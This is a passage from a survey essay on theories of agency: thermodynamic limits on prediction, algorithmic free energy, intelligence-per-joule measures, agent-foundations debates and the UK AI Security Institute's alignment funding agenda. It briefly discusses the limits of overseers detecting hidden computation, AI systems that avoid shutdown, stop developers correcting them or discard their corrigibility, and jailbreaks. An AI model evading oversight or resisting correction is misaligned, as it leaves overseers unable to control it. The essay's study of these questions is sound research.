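Physical free energy places real limits on computation. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of memory releases heat of at least

$$kT\ln 2\approx 2.9\times10^{-21}\text{ joules at 300 kelvin},$$

which is roughly room temperature. At the finest level of detail, the laws of physics never merge two different states into one. If a memory cell ends at 0 whether it started at 0 or 1, the difference must therefore survive somewhere else, as disorder in the surroundings. Flipping a bit merges nothing, so it has no minimum cost.

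Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, found a further cost for systems that respond to a changing environment. Their system has a state $s_t$ and receives a signal $x_t$, and its energy depends on both. When the signal changes, it does work on the system before the system has had time to react. The average energy of the system changes by exactly the work done, so any work that does not become free energy must equal the change in the entropy term:

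$$\frac{\langle W_{\text{lost}}\rangle}{kT\ln2}=H(s_t\mid x_{t+1})-H(s_t\mid x_t)=I(s_t;x_t)-I(s_t;x_{t+1}).$$

The right-hand side is the system's information about the current signal minus its information about the next one. This difference is the memory that does not help to predict, which Still and colleagues call "useless nostalgia".

Suppose a sensor perfectly records whether it is light or dark. The two are equally common, and the light stays the same from one step to the next 90% of the time. The sensor holds 1 bit about the present and 0.53 bits about the next step. It wastes the other 0.47 bits, which dissipates about $1.3\times10^{-21}$ joules per step. If the light changed at random, the sensor would waste the whole bit.

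This equation holds exactly for each change of the signal. Over a whole process, the total is only a lower bound, because the system also loses free energy as it relaxes between changes. *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems* (Quenneville and Sivak, 2018) shows that the bound becomes exact when the signal changes extremely slowly. Still and colleagues derive a stricter version of Landauer's limit, in which the minimum heat is set by the erased bits plus the useless ones.

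They conclude that any system with memory must predict its environment to approach the best possible energy efficiency. This is a condition for efficiency and doesn't imply that physics pushes systems towards prediction. A stone has almost no memory of this kind, so it has little to waste, and an animal may be better off storing a useless bit if removing it would take more effort than it would save.

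### When actions change later observations

Still and colleagues assume that the system cannot affect the signal, which excludes most agents. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *The Work Capacity of Channels with Memory*, drop this assumption and find that the most predictive agent can be inefficient.

Their agent lives on predictable observations, by running Landauer's limit in reverse. If a memory cell certainly holds a 0, an agent can let it become random and extract up to $kT\ln2$ of work from the surrounding heat. In each round the agent receives an observation $S$ and overwrites it with its next action $A$. In units of $kT\ln2$, the most work it can expect per round, averaged over a long run, is

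$$W=H(A\mid M)-H(S\mid M),$$

where $M$ is the agent's memory. The agent gains from observations that it can predict and from actions that it can't.

When actions have no effect on later observations, these two aims don't conflict. The best agent predicts as well as possible, acts at random and forgets what it did. Suppose instead that action 0 always returns a 0, and action 1 returns the result of a coin flip. The next observation now depends on the agent's action, so a fully predictive agent has to remember which action it took.

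| Agent | Most work per round (in $kT\ln2$) |
|---|---|
| Takes each action half the time and forgets it | 0.19 |
| Takes action 0 about 71% of the time and forgets it | 0.27 |
| Remembers every action in order to predict fully | 0 |

The second agent is the best possible one. The third can predict its observations perfectly by always taking action 0, but it gains nothing because its actions are then just as predictable.

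This example refutes the general claim that efficient agents must be as predictive as possible. Prediction can still be a good strategy for robots and animals, which get their energy from batteries and food, because a good forecast can save far more energy than it takes to store.

### The entropy of a single state

The results so far all use averages over a probability distribution. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, instead build on Péter Gács's definition of entropy for individual states. In the simplest case, where the possible states $x$ are equally large regions of the system's microscopic possibilities, the entropy of $x$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, and the free energy is

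$$F(x)=E(x)-kT\ln2\;K(x).$$

They illustrate the difference with a robot that flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. Afterwards, the robot can do either a full charge of work or none. The algorithmic free energy gives the right answer in each case, whereas the usual calculation averages over both results and implies that the robot can do about half a charge of work.

The same definition changes how much energy it takes to clear a memory. Erasing a million random bits takes at least $2.9\times10^{-15}$ joules. A million binary digits of π look just as random, but a short program can generate a second copy and use it to erase the first reversibly. Running the program backwards then removes the second copy, so in principle the whole process takes almost no energy.

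Ebtekar and Hutter prove that, with probability greater than $1-\delta$, the work a system does exceeds its loss of algorithmic free energy by at most $kT\ln(1/\delta)$, plus a small constant. Even for $\delta = 2^{-1000}$, the first term is only the energy equivalent of 1,000 bits. The proof assumes that the system's coarse-grained behaviour depends only on its present state, and physicists don't yet know exactly when this is true.

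The theory also treats an agent's knowledge as part of the physical world. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that tidies a gas by observing its molecules, apparently without any cost. Write the demon's memory first and the state of the gas second. The demon measures the gas and then uses its record to tidy it:

$$(0,x)\to(x,x)\to(x,0).$$

Both steps are reversible, so neither has to release heat. But the disorder has moved into the demon's memory, and resetting that memory to 0 releases at least the amount of heat set by Landauer's principle. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem limits how much a controller can achieve with each bit it observes, and this argument adds a minimum amount of heat that must be released to reuse the same memory.

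The choice of universal computer matters much less here than it does for AIXI's prior. Ebtekar and Hutter calculate that if translating between two computers took a 12-gigabyte program, the entropies defined using them would differ by less than $10^{-12}$ joules per kelvin, negligible for anything large enough to see. In prediction, an error of the same number of bits could make a predictor useless for a lifetime.

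### Bits per joule

Several proposals from 2026 combine information and energy into a measure of intelligence. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes two. The first is the number of new bits an agent stores about its environment per joule, and the second is the agent's empowerment divided by the energy its actions use. If an agent has to reuse its memory, Landauer's limit caps the first measure at about $3.5\times10^{20}$ bits per joule at 300 kelvin.

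The cap applies only if every resource is counted. Takahashi and Hayashi show that an agent with a supply of blank memory can copy any amount of information into it while releasing almost no heat. The agent's score would then have no upper limit, because it would leave out the energy someone else used to blank the memory.

Takahashi and Hayashi compare two language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger model needs 0.45 fewer bits to encode each token of a test text, which saves about 450 million bits over a billion tokens. Training it took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, so the extra training saved about 0.1 bits per joule. But a test text ten times as long would raise the score to 1 bit per joule without any change to the models, so comparing the score with Landauer's limit means little. The measure is better suited to ranking systems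 on one fixed test, as Takahashi and Hayashi recommend for now.

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, objects that such measures don't distinguish useful information from junk. In a toy example, one agent learns the bit that determines the right action, and another memorises an irrelevant bit. Both store 1 bit and release the same heat, but only the first has learned anything useful. Djordjevic counts only information that bears on the system's survival or goal, and states that physics does not supply this criterion.

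*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) measures goal-directed work per unit of irreversibly processed information. Here too the goal comes from outside, through a mathematical filter that picks out the effects relevant to a task. Fagan's extension of the framework to quantum measurement and gravity is highly speculative and does not settle which goal a given machine has.

### Distance from present AI systems

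Landauer's limit does not constrain today's AI. Takahashi and Hayashi assume that a chip performs 250 billion arithmetic operations per joule, so each uses $4\times10^{-12}$ joules. If each operation erased 32 bits, the limit would be about $9\times10^{-20}$ joules, some 40 million times less. Similarly, the minimum energy wasted by a billion useless bits of memory is about $3\times10^{-12}$ joules, less than the chip uses for one operation. Takahashi and Hayashi attribute the diminishing returns from larger training runs to algorithms and engineering losses, such as moving data and cooling.

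For the same reason, an overseer could not use the limit to detect hidden computation. A chip that draws 700 watts could in principle erase more than $10^{23}$ bits per second, so the limit does not rule out any computation that an overseer would worry about. An overseer can still learn a lot about a chip's workload from its power use, but only by comparing it with how that kind of chip normally behaves.

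The physical bounds also don't identify a system's goal. Levine's delivery drone needs the same energy to carry a pizza as to carry a bomb of the same weight, and erasing the bits that encode either destination takes the same energy. Active inference represents the goal explicitly, in $C$, but that helps only if the designers wrote $C$ themselves. Otherwise an observer faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem and can't tell whether the mouse took the new path out of curiosity or because it expected food there.

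## How the theories compare, and whether one theory should be expected

The ten theories have different starting points. AIXI starts with a goal and derives behaviour, the world-model theorems start with behaviour and derive knowledge, and singular learning theory starts with a training process and derives the behaviour it favours. In the table, "exact" means that a result holds in finite cases, sometimes with a stated margin of error. "Asymptotic" means that it describes a limit, such as the long run. "Analogical" means that two subjects share a formula, but nobody can convert one into the other.

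| Theory | Takes as given | Derives | Is computation limited? | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | A reward signal; the universal prior over computable environments | The policy with the highest expected reward | No | Exact definition, asymptotic learning |
| Embedded universal agents | A reward signal; usually a prior that includes the agent | Forecasts of the agent's own actions; when copies cooperate | No, except for agents that are patches of a grid | Mostly asymptotic |
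| Logical induction | A growing list of proved theorems; no goal | Probabilities for unproved claims | Yes, but the algorithm is far too slow to use | Mostly asymptotic |
| Infra-Bayesianism | A reward; partial laws, at least one of them true; no traps | Limits on regret | Rarely | Bounds on how fast regret grows |
| Optimisation in bits | A preference order or target; a baseline | How much steering took place; the least information it required | No | Exact |
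| World-model theorems | Known goals; a competent policy | Causes or transition probabilities | No | Exact, with error bounds |
| Goodhart's law and power-seeking | A proxy and its errors, or a range of possible goals | True value under strong selection; the share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown | No | Goodhart mostly asymptotic, power-seeking mostly exact |
| Singular learning theory | A network, a prior over its weights, and training data | Which solutions a Bayesian learner favours, and when it switches | The network is finite, but the learner's computation is unlimited | Asymptotic for Bayesian learners, conjectural for gradient descent |
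| Natural latents | Two agents with the same predictions; no goal | When one agent's concepts translate into the other's | No | Exact, with error terms |
| Free energy and thermodynamics | A world model and a goal distribution, or the laws of physics | Choices of action; minimum heat | Physics limits energy, but not computing time | Exact within physics, analogical between physics and inference |

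Most of these theories take the goal as given, although an AI's goal is often what alignment researchers most want to discover. Two exceptions are MacDermott and colleagues' search for the utility function that best predicts behaviour and Kosoy and Appel's test for agency.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda for a government-led grant fund, criticises older models of decision-making on other grounds. It notes that AIXI, classical Bayesian reinforcement learning and standard game theory each assume unlimited computing power, perfectly observed rewards or a clear boundary between agent and environment, and that none of these assumptions holds for frontier AI systems. Newer theories tend to drop only some of them. Reflective oracles let an agent include itself in its hypotheses, but they don't limit its computing power. Logical induction is computable,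 but has no rewards. Infra-Bayesian physicalism removes the boundary and the observed reward, but nobody has an efficient algorithm for it. Combining theories can also create new problems. For example, an agent that uses a logical inductor to make decisions can keep taking $5 when it could take $10.

Cole Wyeth's earlier essay *What makes a theory of intelligence useful* proposes three tests of whether a theory can guide engineering. The theory's results should not depend on arbitrary details of its definitions. An agent should be able to learn from experience whatever the theory leaves unspecified. And the theory should have a continuous version, because modern machine learning improves systems by many small adjustments. Wyeth thinks Solomonoff induction does best, and treats the training of language models as its continuous version. Wyeth's grade for it on the first test seems generous,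 because it assumes that the choice of universal computer soon stops mattering, which Sterkenburg disputes. Wyeth sees no continuous version of logical induction, and expects Orseau and Ring's theory of agents as bits in memory to fail the first test, because the best bits for one computer might be useless on another.

The essay also warns against judging theories by their elegance. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Wyeth finds this model less elegant and much more limited than AIXI, but probably far more useful to date. Many video games satisfy its assumptions exactly, and robots come close enough for some of the same algorithms to work.

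### What each level of access allows

Developers can only use a safety measure if they can access the part of the system it acts on. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (Wyeth, March 2026) compares research programmes on this basis. Wyeth co-founded AIXI Labs and acknowledges a possible bias towards AIXI.

Some programmes work from outside the agent, through the rules and rewards that developers can change. In debate, strong AI systems argue before a weaker judge, under rules designed to make the truth win. In an assistance game, an AI helps a person whose goals it has to infer. Researchers studying causal incentives draw the agent's situation as a diagram of causes and effects, and look for rules that give the agent no reason to do harm. Developers working from outside could, for instance, reward a second AI for finding faults in the delivery drone's flight plans.

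Debate explicitly assumes that the systems fully optimise the incentives they receive, so nobody should expect it to prevent goal misgeneralisation. Wyeth thinks the other two approaches make such gaps easier to overlook. The person is a basic part of the mathematics of an assistance game, but a real AI might receive its instructions through a computer terminal, and it is unclear what a terminal's utility function would be.

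AIXI suggests a somewhat deeper level of access, at which developers can use the agent's predictions and the plans it builds on them, but cannot read its beliefs. Even complete access to AIXI's hypotheses wouldn't be enough to reveal them, because the hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and Rice's theorem states that no general procedure can determine what arbitrary programs do. Developers could still use the drone's model to predict what will happen if the drone follows its plan, and cancel the flight if it predicts a crash. This would stop a drone that intended to cause a crash, but not one that would crash because of a faulty map, since its model would predict a successful delivery.

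Wyeth lists other measures that may be feasible at this level. Developers could train an agent only on short-term feedback, so that it doesn't plan far ahead. They could make it pessimistic in ambiguous situations, perhaps by detecting inputs unlike its training data. Some proposals rely only on provable properties of the predictor, not on its specific predictions.

Researchers studying natural latents start with little access and try to gain more by working out which of an AI's concepts correspond to human ones. If they succeeded, developers could look up where the drone believes the customer lives, or state its goal in concepts it already has. Singular learning theory works at the finest level of detail, the geometry of the network's weights, and its main means of control is the choice of training data. Wyeth worries that this level is too fine, because developers may not know which way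 of generalising they want, and a capable system that turned out wrong might stop them from trying again.

The theorems about information and world models fit the outermost level, though Wyeth doesn't discuss them. Both let an observer inspect a system but not correct it. Applying the Touchette–Lloyd theorem requires only a record of the system's initial and final states and knowledge of what a blind controller could do. Richens and colleagues' procedure requires an agent that accepts goals and an observer who can watch its choices.

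Wyeth argues that AIXI's level of abstraction roughly matches modern AI, because developers can read a pretrained language model's predictions but understand little of what produces them. Wyeth concedes that the match is worse after reinforcement learning, which trains behaviour directly and exposes no separate planner. Developers also have some access to a model's concepts, as the Othello experiment showed, at least when they know in advance what to look for.

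In the essay, Wyeth says that results about AIXI will hold for real systems only in the limit, at best, and that the unknown constants are probably large enough to ruin an attempt to give an AI exactly the right values. Wyeth therefore prefers to aim for a system that does limited damage while it repeatedly asks people to clarify its goals.

### The dispute over "we are confused about agency"

These theories might all be fragments of a single undiscovered theory. Researchers in agent foundations, a field that grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, often say that "we are confused about agency". They usually mean that developers should delay advanced AI until mathematicians know more. In *We are confused about agency* (2026), Wyeth is about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong word.

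Wyeth uses "confused" to mean lacking even the concepts for discussing a subject. Wyeth thinks that statistics, economics, game theory, learning theory and algorithmic probability very likely supply most of the concepts already, though few people know all these fields well enough to connect them. The essay compares agency to life. Living things evolve, carry DNA and obey thermodynamics, but they also use many different mechanisms that biologists have to study separately.

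Researchers had an earlier version of this argument over "realism about rationality", a phrase that the AI researcher Richard Ngo introduced in 2018. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, it is the mindset that intelligence is more like momentum than like fitness. Momentum has a simple formula, mass times velocity, that works for any everyday object. Biologists find fitness a useful concept but have no simple formula for it, because an organism's fitness depends on its whole body and surroundings. Ngo has since moved close to the realist view. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he calls the principles of agency "scale-free", so that evidence from economics and politics can inform technical work on alignment.

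One critic of Wyeth's essay says that the field does have a paradigm, expected-utility maximisation, and that its anomalies point to a better one. Physicists before Einstein had many accurate equations about space and time but were still missing something fundamental. Agency has many candidate anomalies, including preferential gaps and agents that can predict their own choices. Wyeth replies that expected utility works quite well for ideal agents, and that we have no prior reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. Different models may suit different aspects of agency.

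Another commenter argues that a complete theory of agents with a computing budget $b$ should become the theory of ideal agents as $b$ grows without limit. Wyeth answers that this is a requirement for any such theory, but doesn't show that one exists. The requirement is also weak, because very different methods can have the same limit. A chess program that examines every line to a fixed depth and one that samples promising lines can both approach perfect play as their computing time grows, but they play differently on a real computer.

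Another critic uses the comparison with biology to argue against Wyeth. Biologists knew many facts before Darwin, and Linnaeus had given them a system for classifying species. Someone who had just learned that system might have thought the confusion was over. Even in 1900, biologists didn't know about the networks through which genes regulate one another. Wyeth guesses that the theory of agency is already more formal and unified than biology was in 1800, but admits to not knowing the history well enough to be sure. The critic is right that a field can have a large literature and still lack an important idea, but that is true of almost any science at any time, so the comparison doesn't show that an idea is missing here.

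One commenter challenged Wyeth to say which of about twenty things are agents. Wyeth accepted a nematode worm, a self-steering rocket and the company Amazon, rejected evolution, and said a thermostat was a very weak agent or not one at all. Wyeth sees agents as a loose cluster of things that learn, plan and steer towards narrow targets, and thinks AI safety doesn't need a sharp definition. The measures of optimisation also disagree about borderline cases, such as the bottle cap and the jammed heater. This disagreement could support either Wyeth's view that agents are a loose cluster or the critics' view that the right concept is missing.

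In practice, Wyeth and the critic who raised pre-Darwinian biology disagree less than the slogan suggests. Wyeth thinks someone could use existing fields to explain agency about as well as evolution and genetics explain biology, or a little worse. The critic calls this a low bar, and Wyeth agrees that it isn't enough for alignment. They differ about what to study next. Wyeth would concentrate on trust, which includes making an AI's knowledge readable and working out what it means for a system to reliably accept correction. Programmers can write programs they can verify, even though they can't verify every program, so building one safe AI may not require a theory of all minds. The critic replies that a self-modifying mind may discard some of its parts, and that predicting which parts will last requires a deep understanding of minds. If willingness to accept correction is one of the discarded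 parts, studying it in isolation won't help.

There has been some unification, such as the links between natural latents and condensation and between Kolmogorov complexity and physical entropy. Each of these results connects two theories, and we would expect such links whether or not a single theory underlies them all. Wyeth's advice to work on specific problems seems sound either way, since the anomalies the critics want to study are also specific problems.

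### What the UK AI Security Institute asks researchers to prove

A funder doesn't have to settle this dispute, and the UK AI Security Institute's agenda draws on several of the theories. Its fund, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) reports that the institute chose 60 of more than 800 applications. Total funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute assessed each proposal for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones, which is easier to arrange for an experiment than for a search for new concepts. In the announcement, the institute promised another round in summer 2026, but the fund's own page, *The Alignment Project*, says that applications are closed and a similar programme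 is unlikely that year.

The learning-theory agenda requires guarantees that apply to agents able to run on frontier-scale hardware. One question is whether researchers can find a prior that favours simple hypotheses, as Solomonoff's does, but lets a computer find the best plan and calculate its regret in polynomial time. For a description 100 bits long, a polynomial-time method whose running time grows as the cube of the length takes about a million steps, while trying every 100-bit program takes about $10^{30}$.

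AIXI Labs, which receives money from the same fund, thinks that requiring algorithms to be efficient in the worst case is too restrictive. AI has always used learned heuristics to solve problems that are intractable in the worst case, and the lab thinks a theory built directly on efficient algorithms would basically have to replace deep learning. It prefers to study idealised agents and then test the conclusions on real ones. Both approaches have limits, because an efficient algorithm with a guarantee helps little if nobody builds frontier systems with it, and a guarantee about AIXI protects people only if real systems resemble AIXI in the relevant way.

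The UK AI Security Institute also wants a regret bound that still holds in environments with traps, even when the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. It suggests password-guessing games as a test. Suppose an agent has three attempts at a four-digit code before a safe locks permanently. Somebody who knew the code would open the safe, but an agent without any clues has a 0.03% chance, so its regret is close to the maximum however sensibly it behaves. A useful bound would therefore have to compare the agent with a policy that is not all-knowing, or let the agent ask for help before it guesses.

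Another question concerns hidden rewards, which depend on latent variables such as suffering or biodiversity. Let $R^*$ be the true reward, and suppose the agent receives only observations and an occasional human judgement. The agenda asks when this is enough to identify $R^*$ and how many judgements it takes. If $R^*$ can't be identified, researchers might still find limits

$$\underline R\le R^*\le\overline R$$

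that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions. For example, draining a marsh might be worth anything from −100 to 9, and leaving it alone from 2 to 4. An agent that compares the lower limits will leave the marsh alone without ever learning its exact value.

Other questions are about whether a theory can predict something measurable. One is whether the local learning coefficient predicts when a model will become more or less honest during training. Another is whether Kosoy's theory of set-valued prediction can be extended to deep networks and, if so, whether its measure of difficulty predicts how well those networks resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training). Positive answers would be useful even if no single theory of agency exists.

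One funded project addresses the gap between singular learning theory's Bayesian learner and real training. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are developing an optimiser, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution, which could help developers better predict which solution training will reach. The team plans to test the optimiser at a meaningful scale and find out whether it can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions towards more complex, aligned ones.
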